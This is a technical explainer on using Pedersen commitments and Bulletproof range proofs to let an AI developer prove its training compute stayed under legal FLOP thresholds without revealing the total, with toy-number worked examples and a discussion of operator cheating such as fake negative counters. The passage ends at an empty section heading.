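# Range proofs for showing that a committed compute total is below a limit

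## What is a committed compute total, and why prove it is under a limit without showing it?

A committed compute total is a count of the operations that a set of AI chips has performed, hidden in a short value called a commitment. The chips' operator can share the commitment without revealing the count, but cannot change the count afterwards. A range proof is additional data that lets a verifier confirm that the hidden number lies in a stated interval. Using both, a company could show a regulator that its computing stayed under a legal limit without revealing the count. Some cryptocurrencies use these tools to hide payment amounts, but as of December 2026 their application to AI compute is still a proposal.

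### Operations, cycles and totals

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers stored in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOPs here are a count, which is easy to confuse with the rate chip makers advertise, operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the count to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate would be the car's speed.

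A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip. A chip can finish at most a fixed number of operations per tick, so multiplying the number of ticks by that maximum gives an upper bound on the operations performed. A cycle counter is simple because it needs no information about what the chip was doing, but for the same reason it overcounts, since it counts ticks spent waiting for data the same as busy ones.

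Suppose an operator runs 16,384 accelerators (chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100) and the limit L is 10^26 operations. Each accelerator keeps a counter, and the sum of the counters is the total T. The operator claims that the slack, L − T, is not negative. Split evenly, the limit allows each accelerator about 6.1 × 10^21 operations. A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second and completes up to 500,000 operations per cycle would take about 71 days at full speed to reach that share. Real training runs fall well short of full speed. If the fleet averaged 40 percent of full speed, counting every cycle as 500,000 operations would turn a true total of 5 × 10^25 into 1.25 × 10^26, and an honest operator could not prove the claim.

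*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this kind of calculation hardware-based. It also describes a parameter-based alternative, which works from the model's design, and discusses checking whether the two methods agree.

### Limits in law

The European Union and three US states have laws with requirements that depend on the number of operations used to train a model. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. Such a model is classified as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties for testing, incident reporting and security. The Commission can amend the threshold. The 2026 package of amendments,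 the Digital Omnibus, did not change it, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's law, SB 53, is already in force. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois and California count both integer and floating-point operations, so a counter that recorded only floating-point operations would miss part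 of the total. There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere, but President Trump revoked it on entering office, and Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

None of these numbers is a cap. A developer may exceed 10^26 but must then, for example, publish a safety framework and report incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that thresholds should be used this way, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Under present law, a proof that T is at most L would therefore show that these duties do not apply to the developer. It would show compliance with a cap only if a future agreement set one.

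The laws count the compute used to train one model, while a fleet's total also includes abandoned experiments, answering users' questions and everything else the chips did. If the whole fleet stayed under the limit, then no model trained entirely on that fleet went over it. But a busy fleet of this size passes 10^26 within months whatever it is doing, so an operator would probably have to sort the counts by job. The inference also fails for a model trained partly elsewhere. This matters in California because the count there includes both the initial training and later fine-tuning or modification, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The EU's count can include synthetic data generation, while published industry estimates often cover only the final pre-training run.

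### Self-reported figures and reasons to hide them

All of this depends on what developers report about themselves. In the EU, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none had an independent technical means of checking whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to disclose evidence and giving government bodies power to verify it. Illinois goes further, becoming the first state to require an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). To check a compute figure,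 an auditor still has to see the figure or the logs behind it.

Developers have reasons not to reveal the exact total. Training costs rise with compute, so a rival who knew the total could roughly estimate the budget. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token (roughly, a word fragment) of training data, so a rival who also knew the model's size could estimate how much data went in. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that among the makers of the new reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. EU law obliges authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, but that protection begins after the company has disclosed them to the authorities.

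The stakes are higher between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking AI development with current methods would require so much openness that it could compromise national security and even speed up a race by passing technology to competitors.

To apply the threshold, the regulator needs to know only whether T is at most L, but it needs good grounds for believing the answer. Cryptography can provide only some of those grounds. A proof about a committed total is worthless if the counters were wrong when the operator committed to it, or if the total left out half the accelerators.

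### Commitments

*SoK*, a survey of range proofs (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024), defines a commitment scheme as a function that takes a message and a random number and outputs a short value, the commitment. To open the commitment, its owner reveals the message and the random number, and anyone can rerun the function and compare the result. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that nobody can tell from the commitment which of two candidate messages is inside. It must also be binding, meaning that the owner cannot feasibly find two different messages that fit the same commitment. Hiding requires the random number because without it, a regulator could compute the commitment to every plausible total and look for a match.

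Most range proofs use the Pedersen commitment, which works in a group of prime order. Here, that means a finite set of elements that can be multiplied together, where the powers of every element other than 1 start to repeat after the same prime number of steps. Two elements, g and h, are public. The commitment to a number x with randomness r is g^x h^r. In practice the elements are points on an elliptic curve, of about 32 bytes each, but the mechanism works the same way with small whole numbers.

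This example uses g = 2 and h = 3 and works modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of g and h both repeat after 11 steps. One accelerator has a counter of 3 and random number 4, so its commitment is 2^3 × 3^4 = 648, which leaves remainder 4. A second has a counter of 5 and random number 2, so its commitment is 2^5 × 3^2 = 288, which leaves remainder 12. Multiplying the two commitments gives 4 × 12 = 48, which leaves remainder 2. The counters sum to 8 and the random numbers to 6, and committing to those sums directly gives 2^8 × 3^6 = 186,624, which also leaves remainder 2. The results match because multiplying the commitments adds their exponents. Cryptographers call a scheme with this property homomorphic.

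The regulator can therefore multiply the fleet's 16,384 commitments, one for each accelerator, to get a commitment to T without opening any of them, so nobody has to trust the operator's addition.

In the toy group, the first commitment, 4, could also be a commitment to 1 with randomness 7, because 2 × 3^7 = 4,374 leaves remainder 4. Every possible counter value has some random number that produces 4, so the 4 alone reveals nothing about the counter, however much computing power an observer has. To cheat by claiming a different value, the operator must find the random number that goes with it, which requires knowing the exponent that links h to g (here 8, since 2^8 leaves remainder 3). Modulo 23, anyone can find that exponent by trial. In a group of realistic size, finding it is the discrete logarithm problem, and the commitment is binding because nobody knows how to solve that problem on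 existing computers.

### Zero knowledge, SNARKs and setup

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the operator is the prover and the regulator or auditor is the verifier. Soundness protects the verifier, since a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The zero-knowledge property protects the prover. Someone who did not know the secret could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange, so the exchange cannot have leaked the secret. Many of these proofs are non-interactive, which means the prover sends a single message that the verifier can check at any time.

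Christ and colleagues define a range proof as a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge. The "of knowledge" part matters with Pedersen commitments because, as the toy example showed, every such commitment could hold any number, so an opening in the permitted range always exists. The operator therefore has to prove that it *knows* such an opening. It cannot feasibly know two, so the one it knows contains the number it committed to. The next section explains how "at most L" becomes a range.

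A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that a general computation was done correctly. The prover writes the computation as a list of equations, called constraints, and shows that it knows values satisfying all of them. A range check is one small computation that a SNARK can combine with others, whereas a dedicated range proof such as a Bulletproof proves only the range check.

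Proof systems need public parameters that both sides use. In a trusted setup, someone generates them from a secret random number and must then destroy it, because anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs of false statements. Usually, many people each contribute a piece of the secret in a ceremony, and the setup is secure if at least one of them honestly destroys their piece. A transparent setup derives the parameters from public randomness, for instance by hashing a published phrase, so there is no secret to destroy. With a compute limit, the regulator bears the risk of forgery, because an operator that kept the secret from a trusted setup could forge a proof that any total was under 10^26.

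### Proposals so far

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues developed from a concept by David Dalrymple, is the proposal closest to a proved compute total. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, auditable chip called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, reads the instructions and data passing in and out, and signs claims about what the AI chip has done. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its signing key. Guarantee processors on different devices can authenticate messages to one another, which lets them combine detailed claims into a coarse one, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing exact values. The design could also support the claim that a given set of devices has never trained a model above some threshold.

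That scheme relies on trusting the hardware. If the devices themselves do the adding and comparing, a signature on the result may be all the regulator needs. Range proofs are useful when the devices only sign commitments to their counters, and the operator, whom the regulator does not trust, has to show that the total is under the limit.

Others have proposed compute accounting without zero-knowledge proofs. Ansari's survey includes a design by Petrie that scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each drawing down a licensed usage allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. The survey also covers Egan and Heim's plan for cloud providers to tally customers' chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. The H100 already has counters for FLOPs and instructions, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who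 wants to cheat, because they are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari judges that on-chip metering as a whole still needs research and development, and cites an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose something more ambitious: proving the training computation itself. The proof can also cover a running FLOP counter. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips.

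*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey, sorts existing zero-knowledge systems for AI into proofs that a committed model produced a given output, proofs that training steps were carried out correctly, and audits of particular properties of training, such as whether the developer added the privacy noise it declared. None of these categories covers compute totals, and no published work appears to describe a working system that commits to the counters of real accelerators and proves that their sum is under a limit.

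## How does "under the limit" become a statement about a range?

A range proof usually shows that a committed number lies between 0 and 2^n − 1, where n is the bit length, the number of binary digits the range allows. The operator claims that a hidden total T is at most a public limit L. This claim can be restated in terms of the slack, L − T, which is zero or more exactly when the claim is true.

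### From counters to slack

Let C be the product of the accelerators' Pedersen commitments, and let R be the sum of their random numbers. Then C = g^T h^R, which is a commitment to T. Anyone can compute g^L, because L is public. Dividing g^L by C gives g^(L−T) h^(−R), which is a commitment to the slack with −R as its random number. The regulator can do all of this alone. The operator then proves that the slack lies in [0, 2^n). The operator needs to know both T and R to do this, so if the devices make the commitments, they must send it their random numbers.

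This example uses the small group from the previous section (remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3). The counters were 3 and 5, and the product of their commitments was 2. For a limit of 10, the regulator computes 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves remainder 12, and divides by 2 to get 6. The slack is 10 − 8 = 2. The slack's random number is −6, which acts as 5 because the powers repeat after 11 steps. Committing to 2 with random number 5 gives 2^2 × 3^5 = 972, which leaves remainder 6, the same value the regulator computed.

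The closest precedent is a method in *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) that lets a Bitcoin exchange prove it holds enough to repay its customers. The exchange commits to every customer's balance, and multiplying those commitments gives a commitment to its total liabilities. It also commits to its total assets. An exchange with a surplus then uses a range proof to show that assets minus liabilities is a small positive number. The compute case is simpler because one of the two totals, the limit, is public.

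### Numbers that wrap around

The operator has to prove that the slack lies in a range, not just that it is at least zero, because a Pedersen commitment fixes a number only up to multiples of p, the prime order of the group (11 in the small example). Powers of g repeat after p steps, so g^m h^r and g^(m+p) h^r are the same element, as Christ and colleagues point out. Hours on a clock repeat in the same way after 12. Since −5 and p − 5 are the same number modulo p, requiring the slack to be at least zero would rule nothing out.

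*Underconstrained Comparison Can Be Exploited to Drain Funds*, the security firm zkSecurity's account of a faulty comparison check, uses the convention that numbers above half the modulus p are negative. A range proof has a cutoff far below p/2 and accepts only numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1. A slightly negative slack becomes a number just below p, far outside that range.

For example, if p = 101 and the limit is 20, a 5-bit check accepts a slack from 0 to 31. A total of 15 gives a slack of 20 − 15 = 5, which passes. A total of 25 gives 20 − 25 = −5, which is 96 modulo 101 and fails because it is outside that range.

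Suppose the true total is still 25, but the operator adds a commitment for an accelerator that does not exist, with a counter of 91. Modulo 101, 91 is equivalent to −10. The sum is 116, which leaves remainder 15, so the slack is 5 and the check passes. The range proof is correct, since the committed total is 15 modulo 101. At full scale, a single false counter among 16,384 could cancel 10^26 operations, and the regulator would not notice, because a commitment does not reveal how large the committed number is.

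Maxwell's *Confidential Transactions* describes the same trick with hidden payments. Someone spends two one-bitcoin inputs and creates outputs of −5 and 7. The totals match because 1 + 1 equals −5 + 7. The spender throws away the −5 and keeps the 7, having made five bitcoins from nothing. Maxwell's remedy is a range proof on each output.

### When no wraparound can occur

A large enough total can also wrap around without any false counter. In the toy example, a true sum of 90 gives a slack of −70, which is 31 modulo 101, and 31 passes the 5-bit check.

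Let B be the largest value that the true sum of the counters could have. If T is above L, the slack modulo p is p − (T − L), which is never smaller than p − (B − L). The proof rejects every such total if even that smallest value is at least 2^n. The condition is therefore

B − L + 2^n ≤ p.

In the toy example, this means B can be at most 89, and 90 is the first total that wrongly passes. An honest operator also needs L to be less than 2^n. Otherwise a very low total could leave a slack too large for the range, and the operator could not prove a true claim.

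Groups used in practice easily meet this condition. Several range-proof libraries use the elliptic-curve group specified in the IETF's *ristretto255* (2020), whose order is just over 2^252. If every counter is below 2^64, the sum of 16,384 (2^14) of them is below 2^78, and a 64-bit range adds only 2^64. The fleet would need roughly 2^188 accelerators before its total could wrap around. Dagher and colleagues did the same calculation for Bitcoin and found that, with balances of at most 51 bits and a group order near 2^256, an exchange would need 2^205 accounts to cause an overflow.

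This margin depends on a bound for each counter. A larger p does not prevent the false counter, because the operator can choose p − 10 for whatever p the group has.

### Bounded and unbounded counters

A counter is bounded here if the regulator has good reason to believe that the number in its commitment lies in a known small range. Hardware can provide that reason. Suppose each accelerator stores its count in a 64-bit register, and a sealed component commits to the register's value and signs the commitment. The register cannot hold a negative number or one near p. If the regulator trusts the signatures, it knows that the sum is below 2^78, and one range proof on the slack is enough. Maxwell applies the same reasoning to transactions that merge several hidden amounts into one, which need no new range proof because the original amounts were already in range.

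If the operator makes the commitments itself, nothing bounds the counters, so each one needs its own range check in addition to the proof on the slack. The example fleet then needs 16,385 range statements instead of one, though Bulletproofs can reduce the overhead considerably by combining them. Each check only has to exclude numbers that act as negative. A 64-bit check allows a counter far higher than any chip could reach, but an inflated counter only raises the operator's total. Provisions applies the same reasoning to invented customers. An exchange may add as many as it likes, provided that none has a negative balance, because they can only increase its apparent debts.

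Range-checking every counter may be worth doing even when hardware signs the commitments, because it makes the scheme depend less on tamper-proofing that works on every device. If an operator extracts the signing key from one accelerator, they can report zero for it, but the checks prevent them from hiding more than that accelerator's work. Without the checks, the operator could sign a commitment to a negative number and offset the whole fleet's work in the total, so one compromised device out of 16,384 would be enough to defeat the limit.

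In February 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance released SNARK-based proofs that it could cover its customers' balances. Within days, *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023) reported a critical flaw, a missing range check. The software packed total equity, total debt and the asset's price into one integer, equity × 2^128 + debt × 2^64 + price. It checked that equity and debt were below 2^64 but did not check the price. A debt of 2 with a price of 3 therefore gave the same integer as a debt of 1 with a price of 2^64 + 3. An exchange could move value between the debt and price fields to invent customer debt, which, according to Hacken, the security firm that did the review, could lower the liabilities it had to prove. Binance added the missing check, but nobody could rely on the proofs it had generated earlier.

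The review also found a milder fault that corresponds to the condition on B. Two customers could each have a debt of 2^63 and pass the individual range checks, but the sum of their debts, 2^64, was too large for its field and overflowed into the field for equity.

### The running example in bits

To keep the numbers realistic, the example uses Meta's pre-training run for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for this run, on up to 16,384 H100 accelerators. Peigné and colleagues use the same run to estimate the cost of their proposed training proofs. With T = 3.8 × 10^25 and L = 10^26, the operator has used 38 percent of the limit. If all 16,384 accelerators shared the work equally, each counter would read about 2.3 × 10^21.

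| Quantity | In FLOPs | Bits needed | In units of 10^9 FLOPs | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit L | 10^26 | 87 | 10^17 | 57 |
| Total T | 3.8 × 10^25 | 85 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 56 |
| Slack L − T | 6.2 × 10^25 | 86 | 6.2 × 10^16 | 56 |
| Average counter | 2.3 × 10^21 | 71 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 42 |

Counting single FLOPs is awkward with existing software. The range-proof verifier of Sui, a blockchain platform, accepts only bit lengths of 8, 16, 32 or 64. The documentation for a similar library, Aptos' *ristretto255 bulletproofs*, gives 64 bits as the maximum. The mathematics would allow 87 bits, but the operator would need different software. Counting single FLOPs is also awkward on the chips, because at 10^15 operations a second a 64-bit register would return to zero about every five hours, losing 2^64 operations from the count each time.

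Counting in units of 10^9 FLOPs solves both problems. Each device rounds its count up to the next whole unit before committing, which adds less than 10^9 FLOPs per accelerator and less than 1.6 × 10^13 for the fleet. Rounding up is safe because if the rounded total is at most L, so is the true one. The only drawback is that an honest operator within 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs of the limit might be unable to prove a true claim. At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta reported for each accelerator, the fleet does that much work in 2.5 millionths of a second. If the devices make a fresh commitment every day, the rounding error accumulates, but after a year it is still less than a billionth of the limit.

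Larger units allow shorter ranges. With a unit of 10^17 FLOPs, the limit becomes 10^9, which fits in 32 bits, and rounding adds at most 0.0016 percent of the limit. With a unit of 10^22, the limit would become 10,000, which fits in 16 bits, but each accelerator's 2.3 × 10^21 operations would round up to a full unit. The fleet's total would then be 1.6 × 10^26, over the limit, although the true total is well under it. Maxwell's payment scheme has a similar tradeoff. A 32-bit proof covers about 43 bitcoins when the unit is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, and about 430 when the unit is ten times larger.

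The regulator should set the bit length in advance from L, because an operator that picked the shortest range that fits would reveal information about T. The slack in the example fits in 56 bits, but the regulator could infer from a 56-bit proof that the slack is below 7.2 × 10^16 units, and therefore that T is above 2.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. A 64-bit range avoids this because every total from zero to L leaves a slack that fits.

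### Counting cycles

The same construction works if the counters record clock cycles. A 64-bit register counting two billion cycles a second would take almost 300 years to overflow. If the fleet mixes several types of chip, the regulator can convert cycles to operations without opening any commitments, by raising each commitment to the power of the conversion factor for that type of chip. For example, raising a commitment to the power 500,000 multiplies the hidden number by 500,000.

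Cycle counts still include idle time, and for the Llama run the outcome depends on which hours they cover. At 400 trillion operations a second, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take 9.5 × 10^10 accelerator-seconds, or 67 days for the fleet. If every second counts as 10^15 operations, the full speed of the example chip, the bound is 9.5 × 10^25 and the operator passes with 5 percent to spare. But *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the model, or 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. That raises the bound to 1.11 × 10^26, and the operator fails. The extra hours, which a cycle counter would also count, probably include restarts and other work outside the steady training that Meta measured.

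### "At most", "below" and two-sided limits

A slack of zero or more means that T is at most L. To prove that T is strictly below L, the operator uses L − 1 − T, which is zero or more exactly when T is less than L. The EU's presumption applies only above its threshold, so "at most" is the right form for showing that a model falls outside it. One unit out of 10^17 makes no practical difference to a compute limit, but the operator and the verifier must use the same statement or a valid proof will fail to verify. Papers differ on whether the range includes its upper end. Christ and colleagues include both ends in their definition of a range proof, while *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) excludes the upper end. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (Morais, Koens and colleagues, 2018) includes the upper end in a formula but excludes it in the sentence explaining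 that formula.

Some claims also have a lower limit. A developer might want to show that its total is above the EU's 10^25 but no higher than the 10^26 in the American state laws. To show that T is in the interval from u to v, the operator usually gives two range proofs, one on T − u and one on v − T. The regulator derives both commitments from the same C, so the operator cannot use a different total for each. Rounding counts up can make a total seem to meet the lower limit when it doesn't. The operator can prevent this by subtracting 16,384 units, one for each accelerator, before proving the lower bound.

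One proof is enough when the interval contains exactly 2^n numbers, since the regulator can shift the interval to start at zero. Bünz and colleagues also cite a different way of splitting a number into digits, which handles an interval of any width with one proof. Some schemes use integer commitments, which hold whole numbers that do not wrap around. Christ and colleagues explain that the prover can then show that (T − u)(v − T) is not negative. The two factors cannot both be negative when u is at most v, so T must lie between u and v.

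A plain upper limit with bounded counters needs no separate proof of the lower end, because a sum of non-negative counters cannot be negative. If the total is unbounded, the slack proof alone also accepts some negative totals. In the toy example, it accepts every total from −11 to 20. An operator could commit to −10 for one data centre and use it to offset another's total when the regulator adds the two. A second proof, that the total itself is in [0, 2^n), rules out a negative total for each data centre. The individual counters still need their own checks, because the false counter of 91 produced a total of 15, which passes both proofs.

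## How does a Bulletproof show that a hidden number is in range?

A Bulletproof shows that the operator knows n bits, each 0 or 1, that add up to the committed slack when each is weighted by its power of two. This means the slack lies between 0 and 2^n − 1, the range the operator has to prove. Bünz and colleagues first posted the protocol in November 2017 to shrink the range proofs in confidential cryptocurrency payments. The operator commits to all the bits at once, rather than sending them or committing to each separately. It then merges every condition on the bits into one equation and shrinks that equation by repeated halving.

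The protocol is easiest to understand as an exchange in which the regulator sends random numbers, called challenges, and the operator answers them. In practice, the operator computes the challenges with a hash function and sends a single message.

### Writing the slack in bits

Let v be the slack, which is the limit minus the total, and let V = g^v h^γ be its commitment, which the regulator has already computed from the accelerators' commitments and the limit. This example works modulo 101, with a limit of 15 and a total of 4, so v is 11. The range is 0 to 15, which is 4 bits.

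The operator writes 11 in binary with the smallest bit first, as the list a_L = (1, 1, 0, 1), because 1 + 2 + 8 = 11. Subtracting 1 from every entry gives a second list, a_R = (0, 0, −1, 0). The operator then has to prove three conditions:

1. Multiplying a_L and a_R entry by entry gives zero everywhere.
2. Every entry of a_L is exactly 1 more than the matching entry of a_R.
3. The inner product of a_L and (1, 2, 4, 8) equals v. (The inner product of two lists is the sum of the products of matching entries.)

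The first two conditions force every entry b of a_L to satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do modulo a prime. The third condition would not be enough alone. The list (1, 5, 0, 0) also gives 11, and an operator with a total of 20, whose slack is −5, which equals 96 modulo 101, could write (96, 0, 0, 0). The first condition rules that out, because 96 × 95 leaves remainder 30, not 0.

To commit to both lists, the operator uses a longer version of the Pedersen commitment, with 2n more public group elements, g_1 to g_n and h_1 to h_n. Each entry becomes the power of its own element. For the example,

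A = h^α × g_1^1 g_2^1 g_3^0 g_4^1 × h_1^0 h_2^0 h_3^(−1) h_4^0,

where α is random. However long the lists are, A is a single group element of about 32 bytes. The commitment is binding only if the operator does not know how the public elements are related as powers of one another. The setup is transparent, so a careful regulator would regenerate the elements from their published seed instead of taking the operator's list.

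An earlier protocol could already produce range proofs of logarithmic size, but Bünz and colleagues explain that the prover would have had to include the calculation of g^v h^γ in the computation being proved, which makes that computation large. A Bulletproof avoids this because V and A belong to the same group, so the regulator can combine them directly.

### From nine conditions to one equation

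There are nine conditions when n = 4 (four products, four differences and one sum) and 129 when n = 64. In both cases, two challenges reduce them to a single condition.

The operator uses the first challenge, y, to show that every entry in a list is zero. For the list (b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4), the operator shows that b_1 + b_2·y + b_3·y² + b_4·y³ = 0. If any entry is not zero, the left side is a polynomial in y of degree at most 3, so at most three values of y make it zero. The operator sends A before receiving y, so it cannot adjust the list to suit y. With 64 bits and a group order of about 2^252, a false list passes with probability below 1 in 2^246. In the example, the false list (1, 5, 0, 0) has products (0, 20, 0, 0), so the test gives 20y, which is not zero for any allowed y.

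That leaves three equations, one for each of the original conditions. The second challenge, z, combines them with weights 1, z and z². Write y^n for the list (1, y, y², …), 2^n for the list (1, 2, 4, …), ⟨ , ⟩ for an inner product and ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The combined equation is

z²·⟨a_L, 2^n⟩ + z·⟨a_L − 1 − a_R, y^n⟩ + ⟨a_L, a_R ∘ y^n⟩ = z²·v.

Some algebra turns the left side into a single inner product, with a leftover number δ that moves to the right:

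⟨a_L − z, y^n ∘ (a_R + z) + z²·2^n⟩ = z²·v + δ.

Here "− z" and "+ z" apply to every entry. The regulator can compute δ without help, because it depends only on the challenges:

δ = (z − z²)·(1 + y + … + y^(n−1)) − z³·(2^n − 1).

With y = 3 and z = 2, the first list is (−1, −1, −2, −1) and the second is (2, 6, 9, 54) + (4, 8, 16, 32) = (6, 14, 25, 86). Their inner product is −6 − 14 − 50 − 86 = −156. The other side of the equation is 4 × 11 + δ, where δ = −2 × 40 − 8 × 15 = −200, so it also equals −156. Modulo 101, both sides are 46.

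### Hiding the bits

If the regulator had the two lists, it could check this equation itself, but it could also add z back to (−1, −1, −2, −1) and read off the bits. To prevent this, the operator mixes in random numbers.

Along with A, before any challenge, the operator sends a second commitment S to two random lists, s_L and s_R. Suppose they are (2, 1, 4, 3) and (4, 2, 1, 1). Once it knows y and z, it forms two lists that depend on a variable X:

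l(X) = (a_L − z) + s_L·X

r(X) = y^n ∘ (a_R + z + s_R·X) + z²·2^n

At X = 0, these are the lists in the merged equation. Their inner product is a quadratic, t(X) = t_0 + t_1·X + t_2·X², and t_0 should equal z²·v + δ. In the example, t(X) = 46 + 26X + 30X² modulo 101.

The operator sends commitments T_1 and T_2 to the coefficients t_1 and t_2. The regulator then picks one more challenge, x, which must not be zero because l(0) would reveal the bits. With x = 5, the lists become l = (9, 4, 18, 14) and r = (26, 44, 70, 19). Their inner product is 1,936, which leaves remainder 17. In the simplest version of the protocol, the operator sends l, r, the value t(5) = 17, and two numbers τ and μ that combine the random numbers from its commitments. The regulator then makes three checks.

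- The inner product of l and r is 17.
- l and r match the earlier commitments. A × S^x is a commitment to the blinded bits, and the regulator adds the public parts involving z itself. The factors of y need more care, because the operator made A before it knew y. The regulator replaces each h_i with h_i raised to the power 1/y^(i−1), and the same group element then serves as a commitment to the rescaled list. RareSkills' *Range Proof*, a tutorial on the protocol, treats this change of generators as the key trick.
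- The value 17 matches the committed slack: g^17 h^τ = V^(z²) × g^δ × T_1^x × T_2^(x²).

Only the third check uses V. In the exponents of g, the right side is 4 × 11 − 200 + 26 × 5 + 30 × 25 = 724, which leaves remainder 17.

The regulator learns nothing from l and r because s_L and s_R are random, so every possible pair of lists is equally likely whatever the bits are. The formal argument uses a simulator, a procedure that produces convincing transcripts without access to the slack. It picks the challenges and the final answers first, then solves the checking equations for the S and T_1 that satisfy them. This works only because the simulator has the challenges in advance, which a real operator does not.

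### Halving the lists

Sending l and r means sending 2n numbers, or about 4 kilobytes for a 64-bit range. The inner-product argument replaces them with a few group elements. Bünz and colleagues adapted it from a 2016 protocol by Bootle and others, reducing the number of elements sent from 6·log2(n) to 2·log2(n).

The regulator holds a commitment P to l, r and their inner product. (One more challenge beforehand ties the claimed inner product to P.) In each round the operator splits both lists in half and computes two cross products:

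- the first half of l with the second half of r: 9 × 70 + 4 × 19 = 706
- the second half of l with the first half of r: 18 × 26 + 14 × 44 = 1,084

It sends two group elements, here J and K, that commit to these cross products and to the halves that went into them. The regulator replies with a challenge w, say 2. Both sides then fold. The new l is w times its first half plus its second half divided by w, and the new r does the reverse:

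l′ = 2·(9, 4) + (18, 14)/2 = (27, 15)

r′ = (26, 44)/2 + 2·(70, 19) = (153, 60)

Their inner product is 27 × 153 + 15 × 60 = 5,031. The regulator could have predicted this from the three earlier inner products, since 4 × 706 + 1,936 + 1,084/4 is also 5,031. The 4 is w². The regulator doesn't know any of these numbers, but it has commitments to them, so it computes J^(w²) × P × K^(1/w²) and obtains a commitment to the folded lists and their inner product. It also folds the public elements g_i and h_i in pairs to match. (The real protocol does all of this modulo p, where division always works. The example's numbers happen to divide evenly.)

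This leaves the same problem with lists half as long. A second round with w = 3 reduces the lists to single numbers, 86 and 231, whose product is 19,866. The operator sends these two numbers to the regulator, who checks them directly. A 64-bit range takes six rounds and a 128-bit range takes seven.

The inner-product argument does not hide its inputs, and it doesn't need to, because l and r were already safe to reveal.

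### Why a false claim fails

Suppose the operator's total is 20, so the slack is 96 modulo 101, but the operator commits in A to the bits of 11 instead. These are proper bits, so they pass the first two conditions, and the lists still produce 46 + 26X + 30X². But the constant term in the check against V is now 4 × 96 − 200 = 184, which is 83 modulo 101, not 46. To pass, the operator must commit to false coefficients t_1 and t_2 that make 83 + t_1·x + t_2·x² equal 46 + 26x + 30x² at the challenge x. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x, and the operator must send T_1 and T_2 before learning x. With 100 possible challenges, the cheat succeeds at most 2 percent of the time. In a group of realistic size, the chance is about 2 in 2^252.

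This reasoning assumes that the operator built A and S from definite lists. It might have built them in some other way, since a Pedersen commitment can in principle hold any values. To address this, the security proof uses a thought experiment in which someone rewinds the operator to an earlier point and gives it a different challenge. In the halving example, the first entry of l′ was 27 when w was 2. If the same operator would have answered 33 for w = 3, then 2a + b/2 = 27 and 3a + b/3 = 33. The only solution is a = 9 and b = 18, which are the two original entries.

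In the protocol itself, the operator might also choose J and K dishonestly, so Bünz and colleagues use four challenges per round. From the four answers they recover either the original lists or a relation among the public elements, and finding such a relation is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. The number of runs needed to repeat this through all the rounds and the earlier challenges grows roughly as n³, which is manageable because the runs are hypothetical. The argument shows that an operator able to answer most challenges must already have enough information to open V to a number in range.

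A quantum computer that could solve discrete logarithms would let an operator prove false claims. It would not reveal the slack, because both the commitment and the proof hide it even from an observer with unlimited computing power. The risk is to the regulator and comes mainly from future claims, because an operator that had no such computer when it made a proof could not have used one to cheat.

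### Size of the proof

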